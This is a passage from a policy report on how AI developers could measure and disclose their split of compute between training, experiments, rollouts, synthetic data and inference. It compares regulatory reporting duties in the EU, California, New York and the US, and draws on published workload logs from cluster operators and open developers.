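| California's SB 53 | No mention | No mention | No mention | 20, possibly 30 |
| Frontier Model Forum | No mention | Left out | No mention | 12, 20 or 30 |
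| Denain and Wu | Separate from final training | Left out | No mention | 20 |

The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum agree more on how to count operations. Both count every operation equally, whatever the number format, and exclude recomputation, which saves memory by calculating some intermediate results twice. If a developer recomputed everything, its chips would do about 8 operations per parameter for each token instead of 6, so a reported 12 units would represent 16 units of actual work. A split measured in chip-hours would still include the extra time.

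The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent, while the European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The Commission's margin may be enough to show whether a model is near a threshold, but it is too wide for tracking a trend. A developer that used 20 units of compute in each of two years could stay within the margin while reporting 15.4 in the first year and 28.6 in the second, an apparent rise of 86 per cent.

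### When one model makes data for another

Rollouts and synthetic data are hard to separate. A developer could update a model while it makes its attempts, or save the attempts, keep the successful ones and train on them a week later. Both methods involve much the same computing work, but the attempts would probably count as rollouts in the first and synthetic data in the second. If a developer switched methods, its figures for rollouts and synthetic data could change sharply, while their sum (18 units in the ledger) would change much less.

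Some rollouts produce no update. If a training method works by comparing good attempts with bad ones, it can't use a problem that the model solves on every attempt. The developer can't know beforehand which rollouts these will be, so it makes sense to count them, just as the European Commission counts discarded samples.

A dataset used by several models is a problem for any rule that assigns compute to individual models. Suppose that the 10 units of synthetic data in the ledger helped to train three models. Under the European Commission's rule, each model's total would include all 10 units, because each model benefited from all the data. That is reasonable when a regulator judges the models one by one, but adding up the three totals would count the same 10 units three times. Dividing the units equally among the models would avoid this, but the shares would have to change if a fourth model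 used the data. It is simpler to record the 10 units once, in the period when the chips did the work, and to list the models that trained on the data.

Distillation from another company's model can cause double counting too. The company that runs the model will report the compute used to generate the answers as external inference. If the company that trains on those answers also reports this compute as synthetic data, the industry's total will include it twice. MiniMax's alleged collection of exchanges with Claude, for instance, would have used Anthropic's compute. The company that trains on the answers should leave this compute out of its own total and report the number of tokens separately.

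Counting teacher models as experiments could mislead a government more seriously. Suppose a developer uses 40 units of compute to train a large model that it never releases, then uses that model to teach a smaller one, which takes 5 units to train and goes on sale. The developer reports 5 units under final training and 40 under experiments, because experiments include models that nobody releases. The next year, it trains a teacher with 120 units and again releases a student that takes 5. Final training has stayed flat and experiments have grown, as the hypothesis predicts for software-led progress, but the main change is that the developer tripled its largest training run.

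Existing rules would not reveal this. The European Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. New York's RAISE Act originally covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the amended law does not, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers should therefore use a separate line to report large runs that they never release, and note any that served as teachers.

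Reward models, which score rollouts, need similar treatment. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train them. It does not specifically exclude the compute used to run them during reinforcement learning, so that appears to count under its general rule. Developers could report the training compute under teacher models and the scoring compute under rollouts.

Customer conversations can also become training data. Under a strict outcome rule, a developer that trained on a conversation would have to move the compute it used to answer the customer from external inference to final training. A better test is whether the developer would have run the job anyway. It would have answered the customer even if it never trained on the answer, so the compute should stay under external inference.

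This test doesn't settle every case. A developer might show some users two answers and ask which they prefer, generating the second mainly to improve the model. If this happened with one request in 50, the extra answers would take about 0.5 of the ledger's 25 customer units, which is too little to justify a special rule. Developers could leave such jobs in their current category as long as all these shortcuts together shift only a small part of total compute between categories, similar to the Frontier Model Forum's 5 per cent allowance.

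### Runs that change category

If a developer records 9 units of compute as final training and then abandons the large run halfway, those units become experiment compute. The reverse happens when a trial run turns out so well that the developer releases the model. If the trial took 6 units in spring and the model came out in autumn, the developer would first report 6 units of experiments and later have to move them to final training.

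A run can also partly fail. Suppose training becomes unstable after 9 units of compute, and the developer returns to a copy of the model saved after 6. The released model will build on those 6 units, and the other 3 are a discarded branch. The Frontier Model Forum would leave the 3 units out of the model's training compute, but a developer reporting a split has to assign them to a category. Counting them as final training is simplest, because occasional restarts are a normal part of a large run.

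The best approach is to label each run by its purpose when it starts and correct the label later. Statistical offices similarly publish an early estimate of economic growth and revise it as more data come in. In the ledger, the first report would show 29 units of final training and 29 of experiments and evaluation. The corrected report would show 20 and 38, and the total would still be 100.

A government should compare first reports only with other first reports, and corrected figures only with other corrected figures. If the developer did exactly the same work the next year, including another failed run, its first report would again give 29 units of final training. Compared with the corrected figure of 20 for the previous year, that would look like a 45 per cent increase.

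It is unclear how long to wait for corrections. The one-quarter lag that Denain and Wu use may be too short, because a developer might spend longer testing a finished model's safety before releasing it. A one-year deadline would probably catch most changes. If a developer released the model after that, it could report the change separately instead of reopening old accounts.

Double counting also occurs when several products share a base model. Suppose the 12 units of pre-training produced one base model, and the developer used the 8 units of rollouts to turn it into three products, using 2, 3 and 3 units. New York's law, which is worded nearly the same as California's on this point, counts the original run plus the changes a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The three products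 would have totals of 14, 15 and 15 units, which add up to 44, although the chips did only 20 units of work.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that a developer report only the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months, if the variants exceed the threshold. The developer could then report just 15 units. Denain and Wu count the base model once, which gives the correct 20. If the developer had trained the base model a year earlier, this year's final training would be only 8 units, however many products it launched. A government should look at several years together before treating a low figure as a sign of better methods.

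### Agents, evaluation and idle chips

A research agent might write the code for twenty small training runs, start them and read the results. Running the agent is internal inference, and the twenty runs are experiments, but a developer could also reasonably assign all this compute to the agent because it started the runs. If agents launched 10 of the ledger's 25 units of small experiments, a developer using the first method would report 7 units for internal agents and 25 for experiments, while a developer using the second would report 17 and 15. The gap would grow as agents took over more of the research, which is the change a government wants to measure.

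Each job should therefore stay in its own category and carry a label showing whether a person or an agent designed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes separating the two kinds of experiment, and the same label could be used for that. Some jobs will be joint work, for example when a researcher chooses the question and an agent does the rest. Developers would need a common rule for these, such as recording who wrote the code and who approved the run.

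Agents also create a problem for the European Commission's exception for lessons learnt by humans. Suppose an agent tests fifty training methods and puts the best one into the next model without anyone reading the results. No human has learnt anything, so the exception might not apply. If the 10 units of agent-run experiments counted towards the released model, that model's total in the ledger would rise from 30 to 40. The guidelines don't settle whether the exception would apply, although they allow the list of exclusions to change as technology evolves.

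Evaluation is easier to define. It is a form of inference, but its purpose is to find out what a model can do. It should still count as evaluation if the developer uses the scores to choose which version to release. But if a training program uses the scores to update the model, the test attempts are rollouts. Engineers can distinguish the two by checking whether the scores go to a training program.

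Idle chips don't fit any of the rules, because they aren't running a job. A split in FLOP automatically leaves them out, unlike a split in chip-hours. Suppose the ledger's 100 units are chip-hours in use and another 12 units sit idle, 5 of them reserved for a pre-training run that started late. Pre-training is then 12 per cent of the chip-hours in use and 11 per cent of all chip-hours, or 15 per cent of all chip-hours if the reserved ones count as pre-training. Readers could calculate all three figures if developers reported idle time on a separate line and noted how much of it was reserved and for what.

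### Which boundaries can developers settle now?

Developers could agree on several boundaries now. They could count operations equally in every number format, record recomputation separately, and count each base model once. They could also put each chip-hour on exactly one line, so that the lines add up to the total. They should be able to separate customer use from staff use fairly easily by the account that sent the request, if they agree on how to classify free users, staff testing customer products, and trials with outside partners.

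Other boundaries depend on decisions that a developer hasn't made when a job starts, so the developer needs to label the job's purpose and correct the label later. Where companies have good reasons to disagree about a category, separate lines in the report would be more useful than forcing them to agree.

| Boundary | Treatment | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats and recomputation | Standardise now | Count operations equally and state recomputation separately |
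| Base model used in several products | Standardise now | Count it once, when the chips do the work |
| Staff and customer use | Standardise now | Sort by the account that sent the request |
| Customer traffic later used for training | Standardise now | Leave it under external inference |
| Abandoned final runs | Purpose label, then correction | Move them to experiments |
| Trial runs that become releases | Purpose label, then correction | Move them to final training |
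| Rollouts and synthetic data | Separate lines | Give each figure and their sum |
| Teachers and other large unreleased models | Separate line | Keep them apart from small experiments |
| Evaluation | Separate line | Move attempts to rollouts if their scores update a model |
| Experiments designed by agents | Separate line | Keep the agents' own running costs under internal inference |
| Idle capacity | Separate line | Report it in chip-hours and say what was reserved |

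With these lines, readers could regroup the figures for their own purposes. Someone interested only in pre-training would use 12 units. Adding rollouts would give a figure close to Denain and Wu's, and adding synthetic data as well would approximate the European Commission's cumulative total. A reader studying demand for inference chips could add up the 54 units used only to run a model.

More lines would also make the figures more sensitive, since competitors could infer from a sudden rise in compute for synthetic data where a company expects its next improvement to come from. If developers refused to publish that much detail, the most important distinction to keep would be between small experiments and large models that they never release. Without it, readers could mistake the training of a larger teacher model for more research into better methods.

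A government testing the hypothesis should calculate final training in all three ways. If the result stays flat under each definition, at 12, 20 and 30 units, the conclusion does not depend on the definition. If only pre-training is flat, the developer may have shifted its compute growth to rollouts and synthetic data, and its progress may still depend on using more chips.

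## What have operators found when they logged their own workloads?

A developer can report rollouts, evaluation and experiments separately only if its records distinguish them. A few operators of AI clusters have published what their records contain and used them to calculate how their compute was split. At one, final runs took 18 per cent of training compute, while at another, pre-training took 94 per cent of all chip time. Much of the gap comes from what each operator chose to count.

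### What a cluster records

Researchers who share a cluster submit each job to a scheduler, a program that decides which chips will run it and when. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes the records at Acme, a data centre of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For each job, the scheduler's database records the submission, start and end times, the chips and memory requested, the working directory, and whether the job completed, failed or was cancelled. Schedulers usually also record the user and often a project name for budgeting.

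These entries are enough to calculate chip time:

chip-hours = chips reserved × hours from start to end

Converting this to FLOP requires the utilisation, which separate monitoring software records. Acme's software took readings every 15 seconds, but the result depends on which measure an operator uses. The standard "GPU utilisation" figure, which shows little more than whether a chip is running something, had a median of 97 per cent in one Acme cluster and 99 per cent in the other. The share of the chip's computing units that were active had a median of about 40 per cent. An operator that put 99 per cent into the FLOP formula would get more than double the true figure.

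An inference server may hold its chips for weeks, so the scheduler shows one long job regardless of how many people use the model. The server's request log typically lists the time of each request, the account that sent it, and the number of tokens the model read and wrote. To separate staff use from customer use, the developer has to combine the two records. Suppose a server reserves 1,000 chip-hours, and agents run by staff send 10 per cent of the requests but account for 40 per cent of the tokens because their tasks are long. Internal inference is then 100 chip-hours if the developer divides by requests and 400 if it divides by tokens. Tokens are the better guide, but an imperfect one, because writing a token usually takes more chip time than reading one.

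### Where the labels go wrong

To work out how its compute was split, an operator assigns each job to a category and adds up the chip-hours in each. Subtracting the total for all categories from the cluster's capacity gives the hours when chips were idle, broken or missing from the records. Kalos, one of Acme's two clusters for language models, had 2,416 chips, so it could supply at most 10.7 million chip-hours during the study, which ran from March to August 2023.

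The main difficulty is assigning jobs to categories. Acme's researchers classified each job by the division that submitted it and by details such as its name, and put jobs they couldn't classify under "other". They also had a category for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Some of those jobs were pre-training, so the "pre-training" category didn't include all the pre-training.

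A job's final status is a poor substitute for a label of its purpose. About 40 per cent of Acme's jobs failed, and completed jobs used only 20 to 30 per cent of the GPU time, but much of the remaining time still produced something useful. When a hardware fault stops a pre-training job, engineers restart it from the model's last saved copy, so one successful run can appear in the log as a long series of failed jobs. An operator that counted every failed job as an experiment would misclassify much of its final training. Giving all the restarts of a run the same identifier would prevent this.

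Researchers who don't log their compute use can't easily reconstruct it later. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), a small research project, gives about 150 GPU-hours for its original runs, but this is an old estimate because nobody kept the timing of individual runs. For 81 later runs with logs, it gives about 45 GPU-hours. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) has better records, which separate training time from the total time each process ran. One set of 36 runs took 624 hours of training time and 627 hours in total. The difference is small partly because each job used a single chip and never had to wait for others. Even so, the paper describes another of its totals, 577 GPU-hours, as incomplete, and notes that the hours of individual phases shouldn't be added to it because they are already included.

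### Job counts and chip time at Acme

Evaluation made up 92.9 per cent of the jobs on Kalos but used 0.8 per cent of the GPU time. Pre-training made up 3.2 per cent of the jobs and used 94.0 per cent of the time. The average pre-training job therefore used about 3,400 times as much GPU time as the average evaluation job.

The evaluations did even less computing than the 0.8 per cent suggests. In a coding test the researchers examined closely, loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5 per cent of the time. The GPU sat idle for the last 19 per cent while ordinary processors checked the programs the model had written, so the model ran for only about half of the reserved time.

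On Seren, Acme's other language-model cluster, pre-training took 69.5 per cent of GPU time over the same six months. Seren also ran fine-tuning and multimodal work, which Kalos did not. If the two clusters were equally busy, pre-training took about 82 per cent of their combined time. A developer that reported only one of its clusters could therefore greatly overstate or understate pre-training's share of its total GPU time.

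Neither percentage is the share for final training, because Acme's researchers sorted jobs by stage, and "pre-training" covers abandoned and exploratory runs as well as the ones that led to a release. The figures also leave out the compute used to serve customers, which ran on a separate cluster.

### Development compute at open developers

Open developers have come closer to separating final runs from everything else. *BLOOM* (2022), the report on an open model with 176 billion parameters, estimates that the final training run caused 37 per cent of the carbon emissions from the project's computing, and that intermediate training runs, evaluation and other work caused the rest. The report compares this with Meta's OPT model, whose developers estimated that experiments and comparison runs roughly doubled its carbon footprint, which would put the final run at about half.

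The Allen Institute for AI has published two sets of measurements, the first from before Olmo 3. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers a series of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Development took 813 runs, 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, while the final training runs took 913 MWh. Development therefore accounted for about a third of the combined electricity and 41 per cent of the 1.65 million GPU-hours.

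The energy and GPU-hour totals don't seem to cover the same runs. If the final runs used the remaining 970,000 GPU-hours, they drew an average of about 940 watts per chip. The institute's H100 chips draw at most 700 watts each, or 840 with the data centre's overhead. The likely explanation is that the energy total includes a 149 MWh run on another supercomputer, LUMI, that may be missing from the hours. Without that run, the average is a plausible 790 watts, and development's share of the energy rises from 33 to 38 per cent.

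The "final" runs also include six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released, which used about 84 MWh. Counting these as development too would raise development's share to 44 per cent.

For Olmo 3, the institute's next family of models, Morrison and colleagues found that development took 82.2 per cent of the 8.34 million H100-hours used, not counting synthetic data generation. In the table, preference tuning means training on pairs of better and worse answers.

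| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training, long documents and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference tuning | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, updates | 503,000 | 36,000 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, rollouts | 910,000 | 80,000 | 91.3% |
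| All stages | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% |

Development rose from 41 per cent of total GPU-hours in the earlier project to 82 per cent in Olmo 3, or from 0.7 to 4.6 hours for every hour of final training. The Olmo 3 study gives the earlier share as about 50 per cent of total compute, but that figure was a percentage of the energy used in final training.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to a longer training process, in which each added stage needs its own experiments. The table supports this only in part. Development's share would still be 79 per cent if fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning were excluded. Work on mid-training and data mixes took a lot of compute, but the earlier project had also run experiments on both. The institute seems to have done far more testing in the stages it already had.

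Between the two projects, development compute grew tenfold, while final training compute grew by about 50 per cent. Software-led progress would be expected to produce this pattern, but total GPU-hours also grew fivefold, which accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth in development compute on a logarithmic scale. The projects also covered different sets of models, so their figures do not form a consistent series.

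Denain and Wu's estimates from company finances imply that 77 to 90 per cent of compute goes to work other than final runs, and Olmo 3's development share falls within that range. Morrison and colleagues see this as corroboration, and the agreement between two such different methods is encouraging. But Denain and Wu's totals include synthetic data and internal inference, and the Allen Institute is a non-profit working on a much smaller scale. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, Olmo 3's 8.34 million GPU-hours would cost about $17 million, roughly one three-hundredth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

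### Why the measured splits disagree

| Case | What the operator measured | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | Final run | Emissions | 37% |
| Acme's Kalos cluster, 2023 | All pre-training | GPU time | 94% |
| Acme's Seren cluster, 2023 | All pre-training | GPU time | 69.5% |
| Allen Institute, models up to 13 billion parameters | Final runs | GPU-hours | 59% |
| The same models | Final runs | Energy | 67% |
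| Allen Institute, Olmo 3 | Final runs | GPU-hours | 18% |

The biggest disagreement, between Kalos and Olmo 3, is partly a matter of definitions. Only 31.5 per cent of Olmo 3's pre-training hours went to final runs. If the same were true of Kalos, its 94 per cent pre-training share would consist of about 30 per cent for final runs and 64 per cent for development. Nobody knows the real split on Kalos, but its figure could include a lot of experimentation.

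The measured split also depends on the cluster's purpose and the period. Acme's scheduler reserved most of the chips for pre-training and gave evaluation jobs low priority. Its records also date from 2023, before reasoning models made reinforcement learning a large part of development. At the Allen Institute, reinforcement learning took 17 per cent of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3. The older cases show that operators can measure a split, but they are a poor guide to how developers divide their compute today.

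Theompute split can depend on the unit used to measure it, even within one job. In the final reinforcement learning for the larger Olmo 3 instruction-following model, rollouts and updates each took 2,853 GPU-hours, but rollouts used 82 per cent of the energy because the chips doing the updates spent so much time waiting.

The effect is larger for synthetic data, which the institute generated on different chips, made by AMD. Synthetic data took 37 per cent of the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3 but only about 17 per cent of the energy. This is partly because each AMD processor contains two computing dies, and the institute counted each die as a GPU. Counting whole processors would cut the synthetic data total from 4.9 million hours to 2.4 million, and its share from 37 to 23 per cent.

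Emissions are the least suitable unit for a compute split because they depend on how the local electricity is generated. BLOOM's final run emitted about 58 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with 332 at the Texas data centre where the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3. A developer that moved its experiments from one grid to the other would report a very different split for the same work.

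None of these operators separately logged the inference used by its own staff and research agents, the category Chan and colleagues most want to follow. None logged final training, experiments and a commercial service with many customers together. A large developer would have to combine records that these studies covered only in part.

### Labelling jobs automatically

Sorting a large developer's jobs by hand would take too long, so classifiers, the labelling programs that Chan and colleagues suggest, would have to do most of it. The classifier for cluster jobs could presumably use details such as the job's name, project and number of chips. The classifier for agent logs would work much like a 2024 system by Tamkin and colleagues that sorts chatbot conversations. It could distinguish an agent that designs experiments from one that drafts contracts, even if both use the same model on the same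 server. Chan and colleagues also mention a standard proposed by Cursor, a maker of coding software, for marking AI-written code. These marks could help identify experiments that agents had coded.

Acme's operators already used a related method to find out why jobs failed. It combined fixed rules with a language model that read the jobs' error messages, and staff checked and corrected the results by hand.

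Chan and colleagues do not specify how accurate the classifiers would have to be. The percentage of jobs labelled correctly would be a misleading measure. On Kalos, a classifier that labelled every job "evaluation" would be correct for about 93 per cent of jobs but would mislabel more than 99 per cent of the GPU time. Developers should therefore weight each error by the compute the job used.

For any one category, two error rates determine the reported share:

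reported share = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Here t is the category's true share of compute, s is the fraction of its compute that the classifier recognises, and f is the fraction of all other compute that the classifier wrongly assigns to it. Suppose internal inference is 5 per cent of compute, and the classifier recognises 90 per cent of it but also mislabels 5 per cent of everything else as internal inference. The reported share is then 9.25 per cent, nearly twice the true one. If the true share doubles to 10 per cent, the reported share rises by only 46 per cent, to 13.5 per cent.

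If the developer knows both rates, it can correct the result:

t = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

With a reported share of 13.5 per cent, this gives (13.5 − 5) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 10 per cent. But the correction works only while the rates stay the same. If an improved classifier mislabelled 2 per cent of other compute instead of 5, the reported share would be 10.8 per cent, and a developer that still used the old rate would calculate a true share of only 6.8 per cent and miss most of the doubling.

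The error rates could easily change as research becomes more automated. Agents may name jobs differently from people, or combine several kinds of work in one job, and a classifier trained on last year's logs might handle these jobs badly. Developers would need to remeasure the error rates each reporting period, using a random sample that people had labelled independently. Estimating a false-positive rate of around 5 per cent to within one percentage point, at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 1,800 independent samples. Developers would also have to sample jobs in proportion to the compute they used, because a uniform random sample would consist mostly of small jobs.

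The effect of the classifier's errors depends on which categories it confuses. Mistaking fine-tuning for reinforcement learning within the same final run leaves the total for final training unchanged, but mistaking an agent's work for rollouts shifts reported compute from internal inference to final training. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish these errors, so developers would need a table showing how much compute from each true category received each label.

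Staff could check the largest jobs themselves. Kalos ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in six months. Roughly 640 of them were pre-training jobs, which used 94 per cent of the cluster's GPU time, so staff could have covered that share by checking about 25 jobs a week. On Seren, pre-training used 70 per cent of GPU time, but covering it would have meant checking about 6,000 jobs, or 230 a week. Staff could not check internal inference this way because it consists of a very large number of small requests, so a developer would have to rely on the classifier and its measured error rates.

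## What must developers already report, and what has been proposed?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to report its compute split. EU authorities can ask how much compute went into training a particular model. Laws in California and New York provide for quarterly reports on the risks of developers' internal use of their models, but these reports don't cover amounts of compute. Several research groups want developers to report the split, though they disagree about whether reporting should be compulsory and who should see the figures.

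### The European Union's model documentation

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the compute used to train the model, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of free, open models don't need this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

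The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, includes a model documentation form. The form has entries for training time, compute and energy, and for a "benchmarked" amount of computation used for inference. That last figure measures how much compute the model needs for a standard piece of work, so it stays the same however many people use the model and doesn't measure external inference.

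In the earlier ledger of 100 units, EU officials could therefore learn about the 12 to 30 units (depending on the definition) that trained the released model. They would not learn the total or how the developer used the rest. The documentation is also organized by model instead of by calendar period. If a developer trains a model from October to June, all the compute appears in one entry, and officials can't calculate a share for any quarter.

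The AI Office keeps what it receives confidential. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of each model's training content, but this covers the data, not the compute. Toner and colleagues point out that the Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally if that use happens outside the EU.

### Quarterly reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and both place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says New York amended its law to align it with California's. According to the firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption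 Debate* (2025), the earlier version instead covered developers that spent at least $100 million on compute, so a company would have had to calculate that spending to know whether it was covered.

The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists what developers must publish when they release a model, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. The list does not include training compute, although developers have to calculate it to find out whether the law applies to them.

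Every three months, a large developer must send New York's Department of Financial Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department wants each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter. California requires developers to send similar summaries to its Office of Emergency Services. This is the existing duty most like a quarterly compute report, but a developer could comply by describing how its research agents might evade monitoring, without stating how many chips they use.

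New York's confidentiality rules would work well for reports on how developers use compute. Only authorised staff may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through freedom-of-information requests. The office in charge may share them with other government bodies. From 2028, it must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about safety incidents.

The office might be able to request a compute split without a new law. Section 1429 allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". The examples in that section are mostly about incidents and safety frameworks, so a developer could argue that the legislature never meant to include resource figures. The office could also ask for the split in the registration statement, which must contain whatever information the office requires. But developers renew that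 statement only every two years or after a material change, which is too infrequent for tracking internal inference.

Enforcement is fairly weak for companies of this size. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Anthropic spent about $3 million on compute every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal on 10 November. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois law's main addition as independent audits of safety compliance.

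### The 2023 executive order

The US government came closer to collecting figures on compute under President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require information from industry. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalised the rule.

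Those reports would have allowed a rough estimate of the share of compute used for the largest training runs. Suppose a company had one cluster at the threshold and reported one run of 10^26 operations in a quarter. At 20 to 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster would do between 1.6 × 10^26 and 3.1 × 10^26 operations that quarter, so the run would account for between a third and two-thirds of its work. The reports would not have shown how the company divided the rest between experiments, agents and customers.

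| Instrument | Recipient | Is the relevant report public? | Part of the split covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office or national authority, on request | No | Training compute and energy for each model |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | No | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | No | None |
| 2023 executive order, revoked | Commerce Department | No | Largest training runs and size of clusters |

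### Bills before Congress

The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set national rules that vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). IFP describes three duties in the bill that would apply to models used internally. Developers would have to explain in a public framework how they decide to use a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. None of these duties involves compute figures.

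The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, addresses automated research more directly. It would require reports on an internal model that "has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research and development. The test is based on what the model can do, so a company might file one report when an agent first passes it and none later, even if it runs a hundred times as many agents.

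The FRONTIER Act could also prevent states from asking for a compute split. The bill as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, outlined a revision that would keep more protective state laws, but she had not published the revised text a week later. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

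A bill on the environmental effects of data centres would require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report annually to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish everything except confidential commercial information. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that a 2024 version would have let companies choose whether to report. The bill would not require operators to report how they use compute, and energy figures for a whole site would not show the split, because the same site can train models, run experiments and serve customers.

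### What the research groups propose

Toner and colleagues find that the early transparency laws "do not focus on indicators of progress in AI R&D automation". Their workshop did not settle on one remedy. The options include voluntary technical partnerships with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and mandatory private reports under the Defense Production Act or a new law. A two-tier system could give the government detailed figures and the public a more general account. Toner and colleagues also suggest protecting employees who reveal dangerous but legal activities.

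Toner and colleagues caution that strict legal duties could have drawbacks. Some participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally, and companies might share less if their lawyers had to approve every disclosure. A law could also specify indicators that soon become outdated. A form written in early 2024, for instance, might have had no line for rollouts, which became much more important with the first reasoning models later that year. The risk of outdated indicators is a good reason to let an agency write and update the form, but a weaker argument against compulsory reporting. A company can send a table of numbers every quarter and still talk informally with officials about what they mean.

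Toner and colleagues list the distribution of R&D spending among their indicators, and suggest that compute for experiments designed by AI could show how far managers trust an agent's judgement about research. But they don't treat the split as a priority, and mark it as neither especially valuable nor especially easy to collect. They give both marks to measurements of research progress, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed result, and to the impressions of AI researchers.

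Chan, of the research centre GovAI, and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, "potentially in the form of industry-wide aggregates". They suggest four metrics to report: the distribution of compute, the capital share, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research. They also advise companies to start tracking how they split their compute now, without waiting for a government to ask.

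IFP proposes that companies voluntarily publish a breakdown of their compute. It wants employees and industry bodies to press for a return to earlier disclosure norms, citing OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-3 in 2020 as an example. Its example breakdown has separate entries for pre-training, reinforcement learning, other post-training, non-training R&D and commercial inference. Internal inference would presumably count as non-training R&D, along with experiments and synthetic data. If so, a company could move a large amount of compute from experiments to inference for research agents without changing the published figures.

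IFP opposes a legal duty to disclose this information, but its wider plan depends on it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. IFP takes pacing to mean moving resources from the riskiest automated research to customers, new applications, safety work or society's defences.

A government could not enforce such a move without knowing the split. Suppose a developer uses 30 of its 100 units of compute for risky automated research and agrees to move 10 of them to serving customers. Instead, it acquires 20 new units and uses 10 of them to serve customers. Customer compute has risen by the promised 10 units, but the risky research still uses 30. A government that saw only the figure for customers would think the developer had kept its promise.

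Even Chan and colleagues' seven categories would not be enough, because none is specifically for safety research. Developers would need to report compute for safety research separately, under a definition narrow enough to exclude research that mainly makes models more capable. Otherwise, a developer could relabel capability research as safety research without changing the work.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Officials could confirm a complete shutdown without knowing how the developer uses the rest of its chips. Checking whether the developer had moved a third of its automated research to other work would be much harder.

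### The objection from competition

Companies have a reasonable objection to publishing these figures, because rivals could use them to judge how productive a company's research is and to spot new methods. If OpenAI had published quarterly figures in 2024 for the compute it used for rollouts, competitors might have guessed that it was working on reasoning models months before the first release.

IFP thinks the concern is manageable, because leading companies in the US and China probably already understand most industry-wide technical trends. It argues that the public interest in figures about individual companies outweighs the commercial harm. It makes an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign competitors don't know about. This exception could be hard to apply to a compute split, because a company may not want to say which line contains the breakthrough.

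Anthropic's prospectus and Epoch AI's estimates have already made some companies' compute totals public, so the main information left to protect is how companies divide their R&D compute. There are four ways to limit what competitors learn.

**Delay.** Figures published a year late would reveal little to rivals, who took only months to follow OpenAI with reasoning models, but they would also provide little warning. If internal inference doubled every month, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did for part of 2026, a figure published even six months late would understate the current level by a factor of 64. Delaying publication therefore makes sense if the government still gets the figures promptly.

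A company could report a wide band instead of an exact amount. If each band's upper limit is twice its lower limit, as in 5 to 10, 10 to 20 and 20 to 40 units, any doubling moves the figure up exactly one band. In the report's first invented example, final runs stay at 30 units while internal inference grows from 5 to 40. Final runs would stay in the same published band, and internal inference would move up three. Readers would see the pattern in the hypothesis without learning the exact amounts, but they could miss growth of less than double.

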